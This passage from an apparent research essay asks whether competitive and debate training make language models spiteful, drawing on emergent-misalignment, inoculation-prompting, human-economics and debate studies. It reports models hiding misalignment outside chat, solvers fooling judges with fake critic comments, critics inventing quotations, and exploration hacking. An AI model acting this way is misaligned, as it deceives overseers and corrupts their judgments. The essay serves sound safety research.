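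Ordinary tests can also miss remaining misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary conversation, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the coding tasks. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They also report that Anthropic's reward-hacking models behaved well in chat after ordinary safety training but kept up to 70% of their misalignment on some tests of independent work.

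If zero-sum games were a small part of a model's training, their effects could be similarly hidden. Researchers should test the model with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble a contest.

### What the model learns about its conduct

The control with the security course suggests that developers could limit the spread by telling the model during training that its conduct is wanted there. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny added a statement to the training prompt that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models still learned to cheat, but in other settings they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. Dubiński and colleagues report that such prompts reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90% in Anthropic's experiments. Golechha and colleagues, the UK team, measured no benefit, but their misalignment rates were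 low and their error bars wide, so the result is hard to interpret.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest why this works. A helpful assistant wouldn't normally slip security flaws into a user's code, so training a model to do so pushes it towards a generally malicious character. If the training prompt already calls the assistant malicious, the flawed code is unsurprising, and training does less to change how the model behaves without the prompt. In their experiments, a prompt that mentioned the hidden flaws greatly reduced the spread of malicious behaviour, while a similar prompt that didn't mention them did not.

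In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether framing stops a model from repeating the unwanted conduct itself. The framing helped in four settings, including reward hacking and flattery. Prompts that elicited the conduct more strongly before training generally gave better protection afterwards. However, a small change in wording could matter a great deal, and one prompt became much less effective when the researchers replaced "behave" with "respond".

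The permission also seems to work only if it is in the training prompt. Jose and Stastny tried to instil it beforehand by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Afterwards the model's responses were favourable to reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents.

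Even a good training prompt may only confine misalignment to contexts that resemble the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues retested models trained on insecure code that had been requested for legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing a class. In another experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt telling it to answer wrongly "as if playing a game". It then gave misaligned answers to other questions 18.4% of the time when that prompt was present. The figure fell to 3.1% when the training data included reasoning, which would often have explained why a wrong answer was appropriate.

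### Why rule-bound games may spread less

No published study appears to have tested for emergent misalignment after training on competitive games. The framing experiments suggest that which dispositions spread beyond training depends partly on what the trained behavior implies about the character of whoever does it. Taking an opponent's piece in chess isn't a betrayal, because both players accepted rules that allow it. Training a model to win at chess or poker should therefore give it little evidence that it is malicious, especially if the prompt tells it to win.

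By contrast, in one of the UK team's reward-hacking set-ups, the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them, but the reward favoured using them, so the model learned to do something its instructions forbade. This reasoning suggests the following differences between the kinds of training covered so far.

| Training | What earns reward | What the instructions or rules allow | Expected spread |
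|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe or poker | Beating the opponent | Beating the opponent | Least |
| Werewolf | Misleading the other side | Misleading the other side | Little |
| Sales pitches | Pleasing customers, sometimes with false claims | Only claims faithful to the source | More |
| Reward hacking against instructions | Cheating | Honest solutions only | Most |

A hypothesis from Dubiński and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. They suspect that framing protects less when a model already strongly associates the conduct with bad character. That association should be weak for chess and poker, because training data contains a great deal of text describing these games as harmless pastimes.

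There are reasons to doubt the prediction. Tan and colleagues found emergent misalignment in models trained only to profess unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder music. Such tastes harm nobody, so people may be poor judges of which conduct a model will associate with bad character. Self-play might also strengthen the association, because the model learns from its own moves. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) placed the same harmful answers in a model's prompt either as demonstrations for it to continue or as evidence from someone else. The demonstrations produced about 30 percentage points more misalignment, although this experiment involved no training.

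The more practical worry is that ruthlessness could spread only to situations that look like contests. A model could be kind in ordinary conversation and still treat a salary negotiation like a poker game. Many of the situations where people would want it to cooperate look like contests.

An experiment could test the prediction with three copies of a model. Two would train on the same bluffing game for the same rewards, one with a prompt saying that bluffing is allowed and the other with a prompt saying that players must tell the truth. The third would train for as long on a cooperative version. Researchers would then ask all three the standard questions about unrelated topics and let them choose whether to give up one point to destroy three of a stranger's. Each test would use both ordinary and contest-like prompts.

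If the prediction is right, the copy that bluffed against its instructions should change most, and the copy with permission to bluff should behave much like the cooperative one. The prediction would be wrong if the copy with permission became clearly more misaligned than the cooperative copy under ordinary prompts. It would also count against the prediction if both bluffing copies became equally misaligned, since permission would have made no difference. If neither bluffing copy changed, the experiment would suggest that bluffing is too mild to cause wider changes, but it would not show whether permission matters.

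## Experiments with people who compete and then cooperate

Economists have run human experiments similar to those still missing for language models. They randomly assign people to one game, then watch them play another, often with new partners. This provides the comparison group and unfamiliar game that a clean test requires. However, the first game is usually a social dilemma, a coordination game or a contest for pay, rather than a two-player zero-sum game.

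### Twenty minutes of defection

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand had 96 people in a Harvard laboratory play about 50 rounds of one of two versions of a prisoner's dilemma. In both, mutual cooperation paid each player 4, mutual defection paid each 1, and a lone cooperator got nothing. In the cooperative version, a lone defector got 5, and each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another with the same partner. In the other version, a lone defector got 6, and the chance of another round was 1/8.

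If a partner responds to defection by never cooperating again, the defector loses 3 points in every later round. In the cooperative version, the total loss averages 21 points, far more than the 1 point gained by defecting. In the other version, it averages about 0.4 points, less than the 2 points gained, so defecting is the better choice. Most people learned to cooperate in the cooperative version and to defect in the other.

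Everyone then played several games once each, without learning the results. In the dictator game, one person splits 100 units with someone who has no say. In the trust game, a trustor can hand over 50 units, which triple to 150, and the trustee decides how much to return. Peysakhovich and Rand also repeated the dictator game online with 237 people, whose recipients had taken no part in the first stage.

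| Measure | After cooperative rules | After defecting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Given away in the dictator game, laboratory | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Given away in the dictator game, online | 27.4% | 16.5% |
| Returned by trustees | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| Return expected by trustors | 32% | 22% |

People's generosity itself changed in the dictator game. Expectations about what the other person would do can't explain the results, because the recipient does nothing. People's expectations also changed, and they were quite accurate, since trustors in each group expected about as much as that group's trustees returned. An experiment that measured only trust could not have separated the two changes.

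The dictator game can't detect spite, because a selfish person and a spiteful one both give nothing. A second experiment, with 122 other people, came closer to detecting it. Four players contributed to a shared pool, and each could then pay to punish another, with every unit spent removing five from the target. Some people punished players who had contributed at least as much as they had. If a person maximizes u − kv, where u is their own payoff and v is the target's, they would do this only with a k above 1/5. Such punishment almost never happened after rules that favored cooperation and sometimes happened after rules that favored defection, but the overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

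People who had played under the cooperative rules were also more willing to spend their own money to punish someone for being selfish towards another person. If we counted only the units spent on harm in those games, cooperation would appear to have made people nastier.

The first stage took less than 20 minutes, the second followed immediately, and nobody measured how long the effect lasted. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two other studies in which people moved from a repeated dilemma that supported cooperation to one that didn't, and cooperation fell quickly from its initial level. Their own experiments also had no neutral group, so the cooperative rules may have made people more generous without the defecting rules making anyone less so.

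The effect on generosity was concentrated among the 65 people who got at least one of three trick questions wrong. Among the 31 who got them all right, it was small and not statistically significant. Peysakhovich and Rand infer that habits spread mainly when people answer intuitively. Language models might show the same pattern, so they are worth testing both with and without time to reason.

Other experiments have found little or no carryover. Peysakhovich and Rand describe one by Bohnet and Huck, in which people who had played trust games with a series of strangers later behaved no differently from people who had played repeatedly with one partner. In another, by Cooper and Stockman, earlier experience had little effect on contributions to a group project, and the effect soon disappeared.

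### Selfish choices without a conflict

People can also carry over a choice but not the reason for it. In *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games*, Bednar, Chen and colleagues (2010) studied 212 students, most of whom played two games side by side for at least 200 rounds, with a different partner in each. One of the games was called Self Interest.

| | Partner: C | Partner: S |
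|---|---|---|
| **Player: C** | 7, 7 | 2, 9 |
| **Player: S** | 9, 2 | 10, 10 |

S is always the better choice for each player, and both do best when both pick it. The players settled on S in more than 99% of rounds. In a prisoner's dilemma, S stood for defection.

| Other game played at the same time | Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma | Taking turns to defect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 15% |
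| Self Interest | 46% | 5% |
| A game that rewards taking turns | 23% | 21% |

Mutual defection was twice as common alongside Self Interest as alongside the turn-taking game. The evidence is weak, with six groups of four people in each condition and p = 0.10. If the difference is real, a game without rivalry made people look selfish. They seem to have got used to picking the action that always had the higher payoff, as Tennant's utilitarian model kept picking whichever action was where "cooperate" had been. A study of zero-sum training could use a game like Self Interest as a control. If the control raised defection as much as the zero-sum game did, rivalry wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

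The players had both games in front of them throughout, so the experiment can't show whether the habit would have outlasted the second game.

Bednar and colleagues also suggest a way to predict which game will influence the other. They measure how varied the outcomes of a game are by its entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of rounds that end in each of the four cells. H is 0 if every round ends the same way and 2 if all four outcomes are equally common. It was 0.02 for Self Interest and 1.68 for the prisoner's dilemma. They propose that games with low entropy influence games with high entropy, because a settled routine is easy to reuse.

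Two people who play matching pennies well choose at random, so H is 2, the highest possible value. Under this rule, matching pennies should leave players with hardly any habit, while a zero-sum game with one reliable winning routine could leave them with a strong one. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the rule is based on only a few games.

### When cooperation softens competition

Cooperative habits can also change how people compete. In *Simultaneous Decision-Making in Competitive and Cooperative Environments*, Savikhin and Sheremeta (2012) put 120 students into groups of four for 20 periods. Some groups played only a contest, some only a public goods game, and some both at once.

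In the contest, each player had 80 francs and could bid for a prize of 80 francs. A player's chance of winning was their share of all the bids, and everyone, including the winner, lost what they bid. A selfish player who expects the others to be selfish too should bid 15 francs. In the public goods game, each franc contributed paid 0.4 francs to every member of the group, so it cost the contributor a net 0.6 francs and gave the other three members a total of 1.2.

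| Average per player | Played alone, first 5 periods | Played alone, last 5 | Both games, first 5 | Both games, last 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid in the contest | 36.5 | 33.7 | 31.5 | 24.4 |
| Contribution to the group | 36.7 | 12.6 | 35.6 | 11.5 |

By the end of the session, players who also played the public goods game bid 24.4 francs, compared with 33.7 for players who did not. At 33.7, each group spends 135 francs in total to win a prize of 80, a combined loss of 55. At 24.4, the loss is about 18. The benefit grew over the session, but the experiment did not test whether it would last afterward.

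Competing had no detectable effect on contributions. But with only ten groups in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so a moderate loss of cooperation could have gone unnoticed. *The Flipside of Comparative Payment Schemes* (Buser and Dreber, 2016) describes an experiment by Cason and Gangadharan in which people contributed less to a shared project when they were competing in a market at the same time.

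Good experiences seem to carry over more easily than bad ones in coordination games. *Behavioral Spillovers in Coordination Games* (Cason, Savikhin and Sheremeta, 2011) used two games in which players choose how much effort to make. Rewards depend on the group's median effort in one game and on its lowest effort in the other. The second game is like a stag hunt with more than two hunters, since one cautious player can lower everyone's reward.

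Groups that coordinated well in the median game later did better in the minimum game. The benefit weakened but remained when the experimenters changed the groups' members between games. A bad experience in the minimum game did not carry over to the median game. This is relevant to worst-case caution because low effort is the safe choice in the minimum game. People who had learned to choose it apparently stopped when one player's low effort could no longer ruin the result. According to Bednar and colleagues, the benefit appeared only when people played the games one after the other, not at the same time.

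Competition can even help people cooperate. *Improving Coordination and Cooperation Through Competition* (Myung, 2013) reports that a competitive environment improved coordination in the minimum game, and that people from well-coordinated groups were then more likely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Because their cooperation depended on how well the group had coordinated, competition that left a group poorly coordinated might not have had this benefit.

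### Winner takes all

Buser and Dreber's experiment has the largest sample and looks most like the contests used in AI training. About 1,700 people online spent two minutes moving sliders to the middle of a scale. They then played a public goods game with three people they hadn't met in the first task. Each player decided how much of 80 cents to put into a pool that would be doubled and shared equally.

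| Pay for the slider task | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| 4 cents a point for everyone | 52 cents |
| 16 cents a point for the best of four, result not revealed | 46 cents |
| 16 cents a point for one person in four, chosen by lot | 45 cents |
| 16 cents a point for the best of four, told they had won | 44 cents |
| 16 cents a point for the best of four, told they had lost | 42 cents |

Competing for pay reduced contributions by six cents (p = 0.025). The lottery reduced them by as much, although its participants weren't competing. Very unequal pay may therefore be enough to make people less cooperative, even without competition.

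Buser and Dreber suggest that both schemes bring competitive norms to mind. In a follow-up, unscrambling sentences about competition also lowered contributions. Many such effects have failed to replicate, so the explanation is less secure than the main result. The slider task gave people no practice at harming others, since nobody could affect another person's score. The experiment took a median of seven minutes, and the second game came straight after the first.

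Buser and Dreber describe an experiment by Goette and colleagues with Swiss army platoons, in which competition between groups made soldiers more likely to punish members of the rival group antisocially. The result doesn't show that soldiers would also pay to hurt a stranger who wasn't involved in the competition.

The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from education. *The Persistent Effect of Competition on Prosociality*, by Kosse, Rajan and Tincani, reports a large randomised intervention that exposed students to two years of competition. Those students were less prosocial at the end, and the difference persisted at a four-year follow-up. It also extended beyond the original setting, which Kosse and colleagues take as a sign that the students' traits had changed. Two years of competition resembles extended training much more closely than seven minutes does, although competition at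 school may also change friendships, workloads and prospects.

### The fixed-pie error

People can treat a general-sum situation as a contest even when they haven't recently competed. In 1990, the psychologists Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie found that most people in their negotiation experiments started out making the fixed-pie error, the mistaken assumption that whatever the other side gains must come out of their own share.

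Suppose a job candidate and an employer are negotiating the number of days worked from home and the start date. Each side has 10 points at stake. Working from home accounts for 8 of the candidate's points, and the start date accounts for 8 of the employer's.

| Agreement | Candidate | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Split both issues down the middle | 5 | 5 |
| Candidate decides on home working, employer on the date | 8 | 8 |

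A candidate who makes the fixed-pie error assumes that the employer's score is 10 minus their own. The second agreement then looks like 8 for the candidate and 2 for the employer, so the candidate may never propose it, expecting the employer to refuse. If the employer proposes it, the candidate may suspect a trick. Both can end up with 5 even though neither wants to harm the other.

Showing the candidate both columns should correct the error. It might not remove spite, but this negotiation is a poor test for spite. Under the formula u − kv, the better deal is worth 8 − 8k and the compromise 5 − 5k, so an agent prefers the compromise only if k is above 1, and a mildly spiteful negotiator would still take the better deal.

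The error could help explain why competitive experience makes people worse partners, if that experience leads them to see the next situation as another contest. None of the experiments above measured whether it does. Researchers could test this by having people play a zero-sum game or a neutral one, then asking them to guess the other side's payoffs before a negotiation like this one. The same question would work for a language model.

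### Copying the designs

An hour in a laboratory is a poor substitute for reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights over thousands of games. People also bring a lifetime of other dealings to the session and know that it will end. A closer equivalent for a language model would be to put fifty rounds of one game in its prompt and then give it a new game, without any training. An effect there would show how the model responds to recent experience, but not how zero-sum training changes it.

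The human results are still relevant because language models learn from text by people who have these habits, but the experimental designs are more useful than the measured effects. Researchers could train three copies of one model, one on a zero-sum game, one on a game like Self Interest, and one on a repeated prisoner's dilemma that supports cooperation. A fourth copy, trained on none of these games, would be the neutral group that Peysakhovich and Rand lacked. Each copy would then divide points with a recipient who had played no part in its training, predict how much a trustee would return, and decide whether to give up points to punish a player who had contributed generously.

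If the copy trained on zero-sum games expected less from others but divided its points as before, training would have changed its beliefs but not its generosity. If it punished generous players and the other copies didn't, that would suggest spite. Repeating the measurements after another round of ordinary training would show whether the change lasts, which most of the experiments with people didn't check.

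## Debate training and the risk of harming rivals elsewhere

If training on zero-sum games made language models hostile, developers could usually switch to other tasks. Debate would be harder to replace because it is a proposed safety method that relies on competition between models to keep them honest.

### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training models through debate to answer questions whose answers people can't check directly. Two agents, usually copies of one model, each answer a question. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each agent's reward is its chance of winning, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. After training, developers can use the model's answer without running the debate.

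Debate training depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She then has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above. Her figures have to add up to 170, but the true ones are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob only has to point to a half with a false count, and Alice then has to divide that half and defend the false count again. After about ten rounds, she is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

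If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. These proofs assume a reliable judge, and Irving and colleagues leave it to experiments to test whether people judge well enough.

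In the original debate proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may both give the same one, so neither has to lie. Many later experiments instead assign the two sides, so a model earns reward for defending a wrong answer in half its debates.

### What debate training has achieved

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. One copy of the model defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one, and each earned reward according to the judge's confidence in its side.

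Debate training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, and the model quoted almost twice as much from the stories. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a model to argue for an assigned answer without an opponent, but this didn't make the judge more accurate.

Attacking the other side seems to have contributed little to debate's advantage.

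| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One side only | 68% |
| Each side separately, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Both sides together, neither having seen the other's arguments | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from hearing both sides. Even the last two points may be partly due to training, because the models in the first three rows had trained without an opponent. One-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, helped the judge as much as two-turn debates.

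Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a much stronger model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on difficult maths problems. The same model wrote a solution as the solver and argued against it as the critic, within a word limit. A weaker Gemini model then voted eight times on whether the answer was right. If six votes went to the solver, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic scored 0.25.

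When Kenton and colleagues trained the solver without a critic, it learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did so almost every time. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore improved the solutions, which are the part developers would use after training.

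But the critics were often dishonest. In early runs without a word limit, they won nearly every debate with long critiques. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by not letting it reason before voting, critics invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. When the solver could reply, it responded with capital letters and counter-accusations.

Debate can also help human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology, without training them to debate. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single model that argued for one answer didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%,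 a drop that could be due to chance.

None of these experiments measured how a debate-trained model treats others outside a debate. Kenton and colleagues leave any effect on scheming or deception to future work. MARSHAL's results in a debate framework don't show the effects of debate training either, because its models were trained on games and debated only afterward.

### From winning debates to harming rivals

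Without direct evidence, the worry about debate training rests on an argument with five premises:

1. The reward depends on a rival's defeat.
2. The model learns a tendency that also appears outside debates.
3. That tendency includes harming a rival at a cost to itself.
4. The tendency survives later training.
5. Developers use the same weights for other work.

Debate meets the first condition by design, and a prompt can't easily change that. In most of Kenton's debate runs, the critic was told to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and doesn't mislead the judge. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to present the strongest evidence against the solver. This is probably because of the scoring. When the solution is right, the critic scores almost nothing by conceding, but quibbling about the problem's wording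 sometimes wins it a vote or two, worth 0.125 each.

It is not known whether these habits appear outside debates. With the weakened judge, the model invented quotations as the critic, but its solutions were much like those it wrote with the stronger judge. A model can therefore have a bad habit in only one role. But the model was rewarded separately as the solver throughout training, which may have kept the critic's habits out of its solutions. Debate training has no separate reward for behaviour in a negotiation or an ordinary conversation, so it lacks this possible protection there.

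Persuasive tricks may also generalise more easily than skill. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained on a judge's votes kept more of their reward on new problems than models trained on an answer key. They suggest this is because a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Arnesen and colleagues found that the debaters who did best with their trained judge also did best with a different one. Both results concern persuading a judge, however, so they provide little evidence about how a model treats a stranger.

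The critic's prompt could affect how far its habits spread. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, bad conduct usually spread less when the training prompt permitted it. A critic that learns to quibble despite an instruction to be honest is learning to disobey, so an openly adversarial prompt might be safer. Kenton and colleagues have trained models with both prompts and could compare those models outside debate.

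The claim that debate teaches models to harm rivals even when doing so lowers their own payoff has the least support. The two debaters' rewards add up to a fixed total, so, as in other two-player contests of this kind, a debater with any k above −1 does best by winning, where k is the weight it puts on lowering the other's payoff. Debate therefore rewards spite no more than it rewards mild kindness. Spite could still arise by one of the four routes described earlier, for instance if the model comes to treat its rival's loss as a goal in itself.

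Like the penalty for long reasoning described earlier, the word limit even slightly discourages spite during training. A spiteful critic would sometimes exceed the limit to make the solver lose a vote, even when the penalty was larger than the critic's gain.

Dishonesty is more likely to carry over. Training penalizes a critic for admitting that a solution is right, whatever the value of k. A model that kept this habit might refuse to approve a colleague's correct code or invent faults in a competitor's product. Either would be harmful, but the model could do it without wanting to hurt anyone.

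Macé and colleagues expect preferences to outlast other learned behaviour during later training, because an agent will generally try to preserve them. If early motives do persist, the model might even behave well in later training to protect them. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, further fine-tuning undid much of the damage, although some could remain hidden. None of this evidence comes from debate. The order of training also matters, since there is no further training to weaken a habit learned in the final stage.

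The last premise, that developers use the same weights elsewhere, is true of the main proposals. Irving and colleagues suggest using one set of weights for both debaters so that they are evenly matched, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. Kenton and colleagues also used a single model. Developers would want to deploy the solver because debate has improved its answers.

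### Why a friendlier debate could be less safe

Debate is meant to make models expose each other's errors, so a strong tendency to do this is not a sign that training has gone wrong. Attacking a false answer protects anyone who would have relied on it.

A gentler format may not offer the same protection. After a talk by Bowman (2023), *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, an audience member suggested copying peer review, in which authors defend claims they believe and reviewers criticise them without having to argue the opposite. Bowman replied that peer review relies on people meaning what they say, which we can't assume of language models. He compared debate to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. He also thought that debates on open-ended questions could give models more freedom to choose which claims to defend.

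*AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* argues that making debate non-zero-sum can give debaters a reason to hide each other's mistakes. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and a debater notices a real flaw in its rival's answer that would be hard to explain. If it keeps quiet, each side has an even chance of winning. If it points out the flaw, it wins 48% of the time, loses 42%, and leaves the judge confused the remaining 10%.

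| Rule for a confused judge | Expected reward for keeping quiet | Expected reward for exposing the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A draw, worth 0 to each side | 0 | 0.06 |
| Both sides lose | 0 | −0.04 |

Here, a rule that penalises both sides for a confusing debate makes the debater keep quiet about a real flaw. Rewarding both sides when they seem honest has a similar problem. Irving and colleagues point out that the debaters could then agree on a lie that sounds consistent.

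Opposed rewards don't guarantee opposed goals, though. In a comment under the essay, a reader imagines two debaters whose reward comes when a person presses a button. One has learned to want a finger on the button, and the other to want no current in the wire. Both would get what they want if they persuaded the person to cut the wire and then press the button. Two copies of one model are less likely to learn different goals in this way.

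Debate requires opposed goals but not spite, so developers can try to remove a model's spite without weakening the contest.

There is little evidence on how softer formats would work in training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree with an answer, so both sides could win. The critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models, mainly by helping the judge reject wrong answers. A single critique helped about as much as a longer exchange. But the researchers didn't train the models, so the models had no chance to learn to collude.

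Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary training runs and got no better results than without a critic. This is little evidence about contests in which both sides can gain, because the game is still constant-sum when a draw gives each side half the reward.

WaltzRL, the cooperative method that Zhang and colleagues contrast with debate, rewards both models when an answer improves. This could work well if the judge can recognise a better answer. But debate is intended for cases where the judge often can't, and in those cases two cooperating models could both gain by fooling the judge.

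### Debate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute outline one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Their main concern is that the agent might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. In their scenario, the agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, and then the datacentre is reset. A separate copy answers the developers' questions but can't run code.

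The argument makes four claims:

- Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible.
- A model that plays this well rarely gives wrong answers.
- Its error rate stays low after deployment.
- At that error rate, the system can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

To support the claim about deployment, Buhl and colleagues would continue debate training while the system is in use. The models would debate every answer and action, for example whether an action is the right next step for the research, and developers would regularly retrain them on the results. Another version of the model would check each finished paper in several debates, and the developers would use the paper only if it passed them all.

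This plan satisfies two of the premises above. The deployed agent is the model that played both sides, and debate training never ends, so no later stage would remove a bad habit. But continued debate could also discourage the model from giving up resources to hurt another agent. Doing so is rarely the right next step for a research question, so a debater could win by objecting to it.

The sketch treats each remaining error as if a hostile system had chosen it, rather than assuming that the agent means well. It relies on the restricted setting to limit the damage. That protection would be gone if a developer used the same weights in an agent that negotiates with other companies.

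Buhl and colleagues worry more about debaters attacking too little than too much. A model might deliberately avoid good counterarguments so that training doesn't reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking, and the researchers don't yet know how to rule this out. Another difficulty is obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

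*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports an early test of a debate protocol in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller ones and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. Guan and Hou trained separate copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model for the two roles. The agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the behavior that training produces, but the model was so small that lack of ability remains a plausible explanation.

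### Changing the training

Macé and colleagues exempt debate from their proposal to replace zero-sum games, but several of their other proposals could apply to the rest of a model's training. Developers could reward agents for benefiting others and choose among models by their absolute scores instead of their rank. They could also search for situations that provoke conflict, penalise spiteful responses and filter spiteful examples out of human data. Macé and colleagues add that agents should still be able to punish uncooperative behaviour, so developers need a way to tell useful punishment from spite.

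Rewarding debaters for each other's success wouldn't help within a debate. Because the total reward is fixed, a debater that also received half its rival's reward would still do best by winning. The bonus would only weaken the training signal, cutting the reward for an extra vote from 0.125 to 0.0625. Developers would have to offer the bonus in other tasks, where helping someone can lower the model's own score.

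Using separate weights for the solver and critic would keep the critic's habits out of the deployed model, as OpenAI does by keeping GPT‑Red separate. The solver would still compete with the critic, but if it only writes solutions, it has no opportunity to attack anyone. Kenton and colleagues estimate that separate weights would double the memory needed. Separate weights would also make it harder to keep the debaters evenly matched, and could make it more likely that the two learn different goals and find a way to satisfy both against the judge's interests.

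Low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that leave the original network unchanged, might be a compromise that uses fewer resources. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters with them to save memory. Developers could give each role its own adapter and remove the critic's before deployment. It is unclear whether debate would work as well this way in a stronger model, since Kenton and colleagues got their results by training all the weights.

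Mixing other tasks into debate training could also help. In the first stage of training, Arnesen and colleagues added one instruction-following example for every two other examples so that the model wouldn't forget how to follow instructions. This might preserve general helpfulness, but discouraging spite would also require games in which a model loses points by hurting a stranger.

Developers should also test, before and after debate training, whether a model will give up something of its own to harm others. Kenton and colleagues already have nearly everything they need to run this test. They trained the same starting model on the same kind of problems with a critic, without a critic, and on correct answers alone. They could offer each version the choice to give up one point to destroy three of a stranger's, using both an ordinary prompt and one that describes the stranger as a rival debater.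 They could also ask each version to review a correct solution when nothing depends on the verdict.

| What debate training has left behind | Review of a correct solution | Giving up 1 point to destroy 3 of a stranger's |
|---|---|---|
| Skill only | Confirms it | Refuses |
| A habit of finding fault | Invents objections | Refuses |
| Spite, with k above 1/3 | Could do either | Accepts |

The comparison would be imperfect because the debate runs used a lower learning rate and took more steps to reach their best accuracy. The models trained with the weakened judge would be the best to test first, since their critics learned the worst habits. If developers continued debate training during deployment, they would need to repeat the tests regularly because the weights would keep changing.
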